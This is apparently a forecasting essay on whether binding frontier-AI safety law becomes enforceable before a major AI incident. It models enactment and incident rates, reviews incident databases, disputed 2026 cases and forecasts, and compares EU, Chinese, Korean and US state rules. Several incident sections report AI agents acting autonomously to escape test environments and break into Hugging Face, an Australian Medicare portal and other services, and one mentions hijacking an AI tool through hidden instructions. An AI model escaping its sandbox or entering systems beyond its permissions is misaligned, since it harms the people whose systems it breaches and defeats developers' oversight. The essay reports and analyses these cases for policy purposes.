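An illustrative case has an enactment rate of *a* = 0.4 per year, a major-incident rate of *m* = 0.2 per year, and a delay of *d* = 1.5 years before the law becomes enforceable. The chance that enactment comes first is 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds. The chance of then going another 18 months without an incident is exp(−0.3), or 74 percent. Multiplying the two gives about a 49 percent chance that the law is enforceable before a major incident, even though it is likely to pass before one.

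Because of the delay before enforcement, even a legislature that acted immediately would have only a 74 percent chance, with these values, of enforcing its law before an incident. Doubling the rate of enactment to 0.8 raises the chance of enforcement before an incident from 49 percent to 59 percent. Cutting the delay to three months instead, as California did with SB 53, raises it to 63 percent. Legislators who want a rule in force before a disaster may therefore gain more from requiring something companies can already do than from passing an ambitious law sooner.

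Most forecasts have a deadline. For a deadline *T* years away, with *T* longer than *d*, legislators must enact the law by *T* − *d* to make it enforceable in time:

P(enforcement before incident, and by year T) = a / (a + m) × [1 − exp(−(a + m)(T − d))] × exp(−md)

With the same values and a five-year deadline, there is about a 43 percent chance that binding standards come first, a 48 percent chance that a major incident does, and a 9 percent chance that neither happens. A forecaster who ignored the last possibility would have to assign its 9 percent to the other two outcomes.

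An *a* of 0.4 is also about 16 times the historical rate of 0.024 for national standards. A forecaster who uses such a high value needs evidence specific to AI.

### Near misses and rates that change

A near miss or a smaller incident might make legislators act sooner. Suppose such events happen at a rate *n*, and the first of them raises the rate of enactment from *a* to a higher value *b*. Three things can now happen first: enactment, a major incident or a near miss. After a near miss, the original formula applies with *b* in place of *a*:

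P(enactment before incident) = a / (a + m + n) + n / (a + m + n) × b / (b + m)

If *n* is 0.5 and *b* is 1, the chance that enactment comes first rises from 67 to 74 percent. The chance that enforcement comes first rises only from 49 to 55 percent, because the near miss does not shorten the 18-month delay.

To estimate *n*, someone has to decide what counts as a near miss and record each one. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) finds that other security-critical sectors have clear criteria for this and include events that caused no harm. It argues that an earlier definition of an AI incident was too vague to determine which events qualify.

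A near miss may also fail to make companies more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between AI developers in which the winner takes nearly everything. It assumes that a disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so a greater fear of disaster does not change the advantage of being first. In this model, a near miss has little effect unless it leads to liability rules or other measures that change what the developers stand to gain or lose. A near miss can even speed up the race, which would raise *m*. The result depends on the assumption of equal harm, and a company whose own model had caused the deaths would probably lose more than its rivals.

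The model's least realistic assumption is that rates are constant. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* found, from a hand-coded list, that AI regulatory events rose from 0.15 per month before ChatGPT's release to 1 per month afterwards. A nearly sevenfold rise is hard to reconcile with a constant *a*, although not all of these events are binding laws.

The incident rate, *m*, may rise as well. If it starts at 0.2 and doubles every year while the enactment rate, *a*, stays at 0.4, the chance that enactment comes before an incident falls from 67 percent to about 47 percent. If both rates double every year, that chance stays at two thirds, but the chance that enforcement comes first falls from 49 percent to 37 percent, because an incident is more likely during the 18 months between enactment and enforcement. So faster progress in AI makes an incident before enforcement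 more likely even if legislators keep pace, unless they also shorten the time to enforcement.

The two rates are probably not independent. More capable models could raise both, and a law can reduce the danger before anyone enforces it. If AI companies prepared early, as American carmakers did for the 1968 standards, *m* would fall during the delay and the formula would be too pessimistic.

### Years, users or product generations

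Calendar years may be a poor measure of how much experience a society has had with a technology. The United States had roughly 100 million vehicles on its roads when the first federal car standards took effect, 72 years after the first sales. By a widely quoted estimate, ChatGPT reached a similar number of monthly users about two months after its release.

Spaceflight differs in the opposite direction, with few flights for the industry's age. Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) counts only 51 commercial human missions that the FAA had licensed or permitted by May 2025, more than 20 years after the first. More of the launches had taken place since 2021 than in the previous 17 years. One of the 36 suborbital flights ended in a fatal accident, a failure rate of 2.8 percent, but a rate based on one accident is very uncertain. Because there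 have been so few flights, the industry's 22-year wait is weaker evidence of slow regulation than it appears.

Whether to measure base rates per year or per unit of use depends on how people learn about the danger. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, in which wider use reveals the effects, from learning by waiting, in which the effects emerge over time. Bad brakes show up after enough driving. Asbestos cancers take decades to appear, and selling ten times as much asbestos in 1900 would not have made them appear much sooner.

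Koh and Sanguanmoo use this distinction to study a regulator who does not know what a company has learned or how far its interests differ from the public's. In their model, scaling up a technology is irreversible. The policy with the best worst-case result is a limit on how fast the company may scale up, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. For a forecaster, this means rapid adoption produces evidence sooner but also exposes more people before any slow-acting harm can become visible.

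How often products change affects how quickly a rule's content goes out of date. Carmakers usually brought out new models once a year, so a standard that took 16 months to come into force still applied to much the same cars. AI developers release new frontier models several times a year, so a rule that names a particular test may be out of date before anyone can enforce it. A duty to report incidents would stay relevant for longer.

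Legislatures and agencies, however, work in calendar time. A session of Congress lasts just as long when a product spreads quickly, and the White House held the silica rule for two and a half years regardless of how much stone workers were cutting. So it makes sense to estimate *a* and *d* in years, and to let *m* depend on how many people use the technology, how capable it is and what its users let it do.

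### The law that was already there

Some critics dispute the whole idea of regulatory lag. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general laws on negligence, fraud, contracts and crime already cover new technologies and adapt as judges decide cases. He describes a cycle, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people admire an invention, then fear it and then regulate it. He thinks laws written for one technology tend to protect established companies and quickly go out of date. One of his case studies is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Gwern had used as the end of a lag.

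The table of lags exaggerates the gap because it leaves out state and local rules and disclosure duties. Including them cuts the median lag from 31 years to 13, and perhaps further, since historians may have overlooked some early local rules. The largest change is for cars, where counting New York's brake law reduces the lag from 72 years to eight.

But general law can also be slow. In 1916 New York's highest court let a driver sue Buick over a defective wheel, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. For another half century, it remained unsettled whether manufacturers also had to design cars to protect people in a crash. One federal appeals court rejected such a duty in 1966, and another accepted it in 1968, in a case about a Corvair's steering column. By then the first federal standards were in force, so the common law took about as long as Congress to address this danger.

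Liability is also weakest for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. The nuclear industry recognized this in the 1950s, when it insisted on government insurance. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) accepts much of the case for general law and recommends technology-specific rules only where technology-neutral ones are impossible or impractical. It includes nuclear power among those exceptions and treats general-purpose AI as comparable because of the risk of catastrophic harm.

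Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to the common picture of law racing to catch up with technology for a different reason, which is that it puts both on a single track where one can be ahead. In her view, lawyers face four separate problems. A new technology may need special rules, it may be unclear how existing rules apply, those rules may cover too much or too little, or the reason for them may have disappeared. Many inventions, such as the electric can opener, cause none of these problems and need no new law, so the absence of one is not a lag.

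The lag from deployment to a standard measures only the first problem. Britain's embryo law of 1990 counts as a success after 13 years, although the courts only settled in 2003 whether it covered cloned embryos. The lag also starts before anyone knows whether a technology needs a rule, so regulators may have chosen to spend part of it learning. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* counts this among the good reasons for delay, because a premature rule can be too strict or too weak.

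This explanation fits CFCs before 1974, when nobody suspected the danger, but not asbestos after 1930, by which time the British government's own study had confirmed the danger. Only four of the 47 years for CFCs came after the first scientific warning, compared with 33 of the 52 years for asbestos in Britain.

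## AI incidents so far, measured against the thresholds

By December 2026 no event had clearly counted as a major AI incident under the default threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Two events that year did enough harm, but people dispute how much AI contributed to them. An American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, in February, and hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October.

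### Counts of reported incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. It listed 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field. The total for 2023 was 149, so the count grew by about 55 percent in each of the next two years.

The best guide for 2026 is the number of new entries in the database, which are numbered in order. The entries for August to October 2025 in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) start at 1153, and those for May to July 2026 in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) end at 1618. That makes 466 new entries in a year, but many describe older events. Of the 148 entries added from May to July 2026, at least 47 concern events before 2026, including one from 2020.

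These numbers depend heavily on who is looking for incidents. Booth (2026), in TIME, calls the database "a crowd-sourced repository of media reports." Human editors check each submission, which makes the records more reliable, but Stanford HAI notes that coverage leans toward English-language media and highly visible cases. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton noticed reports of fake videos around an election there, then searched for earlier cases. He warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs.

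Each incident also counts once, whatever its size. The Minab strike has one entry, and so does a graduation ceremony at an Arizona college where a name-reading system skipped graduates. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to grade severity because there are too many incidents for people to classify by hand, but the models can't grade losses that the news reports left out.

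The OECD's larger monitor collects incidents automatically from news in several languages. It found 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025. But the OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann 2025) attributes the surge in incidents to wider deployment and use. If use is growing faster than incidents, each use is becoming safer even though the number of incidents is rising.

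*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that the counts are severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law makes them report only serious cases. This is probably true of small harms, such as bad medical advice that never reaches the news. Journalists would almost certainly report an event that killed 50 people, but they could easily overlook AI's part in it.

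### Deaths linked to chatbots

In February 2024 a 14-year-old died by suicide after becoming dependent on an AI companion that had ignored his suicidal thoughts, according to Williams and Scurrell. Families have since sued over other deaths. Atherton lists allegations that OpenAI failed to intervene in conversations before a Montreal web developer's suicide in 2025. Atherton also lists allegations that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. By October 2026 OpenAI faced more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026).

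Even if every allegation is true, each case involves only a few deaths, so none counts as a major incident. If the threshold were one death, however, any death in 2024 or 2025 that a model contributed to would mean the incident came before California's SB 53.

It is much harder to say whether chatbots have contributed to 50 deaths in total. About 700,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year. If a tenth of them use chatbots, about 70,000 users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. A suicide after a troubling conversation is therefore weak evidence by itself that the chatbot contributed. Chat logs can provide better evidence, for example if they show that a model discouraged someone from seeking help.

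The same arithmetic means a real effect could go unnoticed. If chatbots caused one in every thousand of those 70,000 deaths, that would be 70 deaths a year, too few to notice in national statistics. Chatbots may also have talked some people out of suicide, and those cases rarely reach a court or a newspaper. Deaths caused by chatbots could pass 50 without any single event that shocks legislators, as with road deaths before 1966.

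### Breaches by AI agents

In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that two models it had been testing, one of them unreleased, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the models acted autonomously and that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. OpenAI later disclosed that the agent had also entered four other public services, according to *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026).

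In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable," according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

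AI's role is clearer in these breaches than in any other case, because no human attacker took part and OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done. But neither breach caused a known death or a loss anywhere near $1 billion, so they are closer to near misses. They show that frontier models can get into systems their developers never meant them to touch, which makes a damaging breach more plausible. Still, most breaches by human hackers cost far less than $1 billion, so even frequent breaches by AI agents might continue for some time without causing a major incident.

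### AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported that the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

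Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose roughly eightfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figures do not count those separately.

AI was a tool in these attacks, and its contribution varied. None of the known attacks in this wave caused $1 billion in damage by itself, but their combined damage may well exceed that. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, about double the 2022 figure, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). If AI contributed materially to only a twentieth of those losses, that share would exceed $1 billion in one year in one country.

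Individual AI frauds have been much smaller. Williams and Scurrell's survey of harms includes a case from early 2024 in which a finance employee transferred $25 million, a fortieth of the threshold, after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. Atherton lists a platform with reported AI features whose users included scam networks linked to $75 million in proceeds, less than a tenth of the threshold.

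### The Binance theft

The theft from Binance in late October 2026 was more than six times the $1 billion threshold. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). In November, Futurism reported that Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

The AI tool belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), argues that the tool was the only new element in the hack and that the other steps needed no AI. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, without such a tool, by compromising a supplier of its wallet software, so they might well have found another way into Binance.

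But AI could still have contributed even though the thieves had another route. Most people would say that an unlocked window contributed to a burglary, even if the burglar might otherwise have forced the door. The AI tool made a material contribution, in the ordinary sense of the words, if it gave the thieves access that they then used to take the money, but not if it only saved them some time.

Under a stricter test, the theft would count only if the AI did something that ordinary software would not have done. Attackers can also hijack ordinary administrative software, and nobody would call the result an AI incident. The case for counting the theft is stronger if the attackers exploited a weakness particular to AI, such as a model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in the text it reads. For a forecast about frontier AI, it also matters whether a frontier model powered the tool.

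### The strike on Minab

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One strike hit the school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing American officials, that blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

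The death toll is more than double the threshold, so whether the strike counts depends on what AI contributed. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

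If the main cause was an old record that listed the building as a military site, human planners could have made the same mistake without AI. American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 partly because of outdated maps, long before they had such systems. AI may still have contributed by speeding up targeting. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets in advance, but faster targeting leaves less time to notice that a building has become a school.

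Atherton is similarly cautious in the database's entry, which describes a "purportedly" AI-enabled system that was "reportedly" implicated. The evidence of AI's role in the strike is therefore weaker than in the Binance case, where the company's investigation found that the attackers had used an AI tool. Military secrecy may keep it that way for years.

### A failure to warn

In an older case, AI may have contributed to deaths by failing to prevent them. In February 2023, Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones underestimated a huge earthquake in southern Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people, according to an entry in Atherton's list. The earthquakes that day killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey. If accurate warnings would have saved one in a thousand of them, the failure contributed to about 50 deaths.

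Counting such failures would penalize safety systems, since people without an alert system would have been no better off. The alert system also did not involve frontier AI. It would belong in a count of harms from algorithms in general, but even there, the number of lives a few seconds' warning would have saved is a guess.

| Case | Harm | AI's part | Evidence about AI's part | 50 deaths or $1 billion? |
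|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths linked to chatbots | A few deaths per case at most | Alleged contributor | Lawsuits and some chat logs | Not met; no single event is large enough |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | No known deaths or large loss | Cause | Strong; OpenAI acknowledged it | Not met; too little harm |
| Medicare portal breach, 2026 | Minor direct effects | Cause | Strong | Not met; too little harm |
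| Cyberattacks, autumn 2026 | Many losses, total unknown | Tool | Good for the trend, weak for single attacks | Not met by any known attack; perhaps met in total |
| Binance theft, 2026 | About $6.3 billion | Hijacked tool | Binance's investigation | Disputed; enough damage, uncertain contribution |
| Minab strike, 2026 | About 120 children killed | Part of the targeting system | Weak; no official findings | Disputed; enough deaths, unknown contribution |
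| Earthquake alerts, 2023 | More than 50,000 killed by the earthquakes | Failed to warn | Fair for the failure, weak for its effect | Not met for frontier AI; disputed for other AI |

If AI has to be the main cause, no major incident had occurred by December 2026. If any significant contribution is enough, the Binance theft probably qualifies and the Minab strike may.

### Forecasts of incident counts

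If the yearly number of incidents in the AI Incident Database keeps growing by 55 percent a year, the database will have about 560 for 2026 and more than 3,000 for 2030. A more careful projection used Poisson regression, a standard way to model counts that also gives a range of uncertainty, and put the 2030 figure at 1,250 to 2,500. The model was fitted to the database's yearly totals through part of 2025, with extra weight on recent years. Its median for 2025 was 302, below the 362 that the database eventually showed, partly because editors keep adding incidents after the year has ended.

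Both projections assume that reporting habits will stay the same. If newspapers cover fewer deepfake scams, the count could fall even as the scams spread. A new legal duty to report incidents could raise the count suddenly.

### Forecasts of major incidents

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked for the chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert answered 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the general public 35 percent. If such an event happened, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25 percent chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2035.

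The forecasters most often expected the incident to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. The two disputed cases of 2026 are a cyber theft and a military strike. The survey took place almost three months after the Minab strike, so the forecasters evidently did not think the strike had already settled the question.

Prediction markets give much higher chances. In Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a small market with play money, traders gave a 25 percent chance by the end of 2026 and 71 percent by the end of 2030, as of 30 October 2025. Under the market's rules, the AI's decisions or output must directly cause the harm, and each death counts as $10 million. The deaths in Minab would count as $1.2 billion, so whether they met the threshold would depend only on whether AI had directly caused them.

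In October 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave an 80 percent chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, and a 40 percent chance that one would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. In May 2026, traders in the Manifold market *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* gave a 25 percent chance of an incident above $100 million that year.

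These forecasts cover different periods, so yearly rates make them easier to compare. If an event has probability *p* of happening within *t* years, and its yearly rate is constant, that rate is −ln(1 − *p*) / *t*. For the survey, *p* is roughly the chance of an event by 2050 multiplied by the chance that it would come by 2035 if it happened, which gives 31 percent for experts.

| Forecast | Event | Chance | Implied rate per year |
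|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 31% by the end of 2035 | 0.04 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 35% by the end of 2035 | 0.05 |
| Manifold | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 71% by the end of 2030 | 0.24 |
| Metaculus | 100 deaths or $1 billion | 80% before 2032 | 0.26 |
| Metaculus | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | 40% before 2032 | 0.08 |
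| Manifold | Loss of control, $100 million | 25% by the end of 2026 | 0.45 |

The survey's rate is about a fifth of the markets' rate for a $1 billion event. Part of the difference comes from the survey's damage threshold, which is 100 times higher. The forecasters also differ, since anyone can join a prediction market, and those who bet on AI disasters may worry about them more than most people do. The survey's panel was chosen more carefully, but it answered before the Binance theft and before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

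Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. *Probability of AI caused disaster* compares questions from the two sites and finds a case in which forecasters rated a disaster with 1,000,000 deaths as more likely than one with 100,000. It attributes this to differences in the questions' criteria, such as whether malicious use and economic damage count.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. Assuming business as usual, they gave each of 18 risks a greater than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave only about a 16 percent chance by 2031 of an event that could kill as few as 50 people.

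The two figures can't both be right if they describe the same thing. The 18 risks overlap, and several of them, such as false information, could cause $100 billion in losses gradually, without any single event. People also tend to give probabilities that are too high when they consider many dangers one at a time. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to single events.

### Why small incidents say little about large ones

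A fixed ratio of small to large AI incidents would let us estimate the rate of large ones from the growth in small ones, but such a ratio can hold only if both have the same causes. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, proposed a ratio for workplace accidents, with 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury for every major injury. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, however, and after an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel found that the company had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for a sign that its processes were safe.

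Most entries in the AI Incident Database record harms that, like slips and falls, don't grow into disasters however often they happen. False legal citations and fake celebrity videos, for example, do not make an attack on a power grid more likely. Among the entries from May to July 2026, the 11 about agents and cybersecurity are more informative about the risk of a disaster than the other 137.

There is also a mathematical reason. The sizes of many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, in which the number of events falls by a constant factor each time the size rises tenfold. Suppose that each of the 362 incidents of 2025 did at least $100,000 of harm. A $1 billion event is 10,000 times larger, so the expected number of such events per year is

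362 × 10,000^(−α)

where α determines how quickly large events become rare. If α is 1, the result is 0.036 a year, or one event in about 28 years. If α is 0.5, it is 3.6 a year, and if α is 1.5, it is one in about 2,800 years. Doubling the number of small incidents would only double these results, while a plausible change in α alters them 100-fold. To estimate α, someone would need reliable figures for the largest losses, and there have been too few of those.

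### A yearly rate for major incidents

Frontier AI has had zero, one or two major incidents in the four years since ChatGPT's release, depending on whether Binance and Minab count. That gives a rate of 0 to 0.5 per year. Even a count of zero would be compatible with a true rate as high as 0.75 per year, because at that rate there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing no incidents in four years.

A second estimate starts from cyber disasters of any cause. By common estimates, at least seven incidents since 2017 have each cost $1 billion or more: the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017, the attack on the American payment company Change Healthcare and the faulty CrowdStrike software update in 2024, the Bybit theft and the attack on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, and the Binance theft. That is about 0.7 per year. AI will contribute materially to a growing share of such events as attackers and programmers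 use it for more of their work. If that share is between a tenth and a half over the next few years, the rate of such AI incidents will be 0.07 to 0.35 per year, not counting events that kill people without a large financial loss.

The forecasts in the table put the probability of an event of about the right size between 0.04 and 0.26. The survey's figures of 0.04 and 0.05 are probably too low for the default threshold, because a $5 billion loss would meet that threshold but not the survey's. The market figures come from small groups, and their questions exclude some attacks in which people use AI as a tool, which the default definition includes.

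Together, these estimates support a range of 0.05 to 0.5 major incidents per year, with 0.2 as a reasonable central value. If only incidents with AI as the main cause count, a range of 0.04 to 0.25 is more suitable, with a central value of 0.1.

| Meaning of "contributed" | Rate per year | Chance of at least one by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Material contribution, low | 0.05 | 18% |
| Material contribution, central | 0.2 | 55% |
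| Material contribution, high | 0.5 | 86% |
| Main cause, central | 0.1 | 33% |

The table assumes constant rates. Both disputed cases and the breaches by OpenAI's agents happened in 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, so the rate has probably been rising. Better defenses could slow the rise, because AI also helps programmers find and fix the flaws that attackers use. For a forecast extending beyond 2030, the upper half of the range is more plausible than the lower half.

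## Binding AI rules so far, and those proposed

By December 2026, binding rules for advanced AI were in force in the European Union, China, South Korea and California, and New York's were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. California and New York require only disclosure. The EU and South Korea require developers to assess and reduce risks, but neither sets a fixed level of safety. China sets a fixed level, with numerical pass marks, but mainly for what chatbots write. The United States has no federal safety standard for frontier AI.

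| Rule | First proposed | Enacted | Enforceable | Who has the main safety duties | Highest penalty | Closest rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁵ training operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Required testing |
| China's generative AI measures | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | Companies that offer generative AI to the public | Suspension of the service | Release approval, mainly for content |
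| South Korea's AI Basic Act | July 2020 | January 2025 | January 2026, with a grace period for fines | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | 30 million won, about $20,000 | Required risk management |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 2027 | As in California | $3 million for a repeat violation | Disclosure |

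### The EU's testing duty and its first investigations

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI by use, with strict rules for areas such as hiring and policing. It set no duties for developers of general-purpose models. Negotiators added those after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Developers of new general-purpose models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce these duties until a year later.

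Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. If training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties go beyond disclosure, since a developer that reported a serious danger but did nothing about it would break the European law.

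The act does not define how much risk is acceptable. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that explains how to comply, but it lets each developer propose and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the act and show by other means that it does.

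Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so a fine of 3 percent of revenue would be about $12 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. Developers do not need the Commission's permission before releasing a model.

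According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act doesn't apply to such testing because it exempts research, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026).

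The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If the lawyers are right, Europe's strongest AI duties do not apply at the stage when these breaches happened. But the act also requires developers of the largest models to reduce risks that stem from a model's "development", as well as its sale and use. The timing could also be disputed, because OpenAI's agents broke into the Australian Medicare portal and Hugging Face in June and July, after the duties began but before the Commission could fine developers for breaching them.

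### California, New York and Illinois

California nearly adopted a stricter law before SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to build in safeguards and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he wanted rules with better evidence behind them. He appointed a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended more transparency. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, then added the disclosure duties to SB 53.

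Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists Illinois as the third state to enact transparency, safety-framework and incident-reporting rules for frontier AI.

These laws resemble each other because legislators copied a model that companies had already partly adopted. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write, follow and publish safety frameworks. Copying existing practice made the laws easy to obey and quick to bring into force, but it also means they may have changed less than their number suggests. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that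 California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad. One such choice is how closely officials check whether a company has followed its own framework, since without checks the law would in practice only make companies publish their frameworks.

### China's approval system for chatbots

On 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. The final version took effect on 15 August. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm before opening the service to the public. Under the rules this is a filing, but in practice officials test the model and decide whether to register it, so it is a form of release approval. They had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

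A technical standard from February 2024 sets pass marks that are more precise than anything in Western AI law. A company samples at least 1,000 questions from a larger test bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate sample of questions that it should not answer.

But the standard's 31 risks concern matters such as political content, discrimination and privacy. It mentions biological weapons and models that copy themselves only as long-term risks that developers should watch, and sets no pass mark for them. The rules also apply only to services for the public, so a company can train a dangerous model and use it internally without approval. China therefore introduced release approval before any major AI incident, but that approval does not cover the catastrophic risks that California's law describes.

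### South Korea's small fines

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, after more than four years of competing bills. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A developer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling accidents and send the results to the science ministry.

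The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. After that, the ministry can fine a company that neglects its safety duties only if the company disobeys an order to stop or correct the violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, which is trivial for any company able to train such a model, so the order matters more than the fine. The act still counts as a binding standard, though it is weak.

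### Federal orders in the United States

In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order containing the first binding federal rule for frontier models. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. The first reports were due in January 2024. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He didn't need Congress to do so because the rule rested on an executive order.

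The Trump administration at first tried to prevent AI regulation, including state regulation. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates a "remarkable shift" to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

In an order signed on 2 June, Trump asked developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Submission is voluntary, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Mills (2026) writes in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before release.

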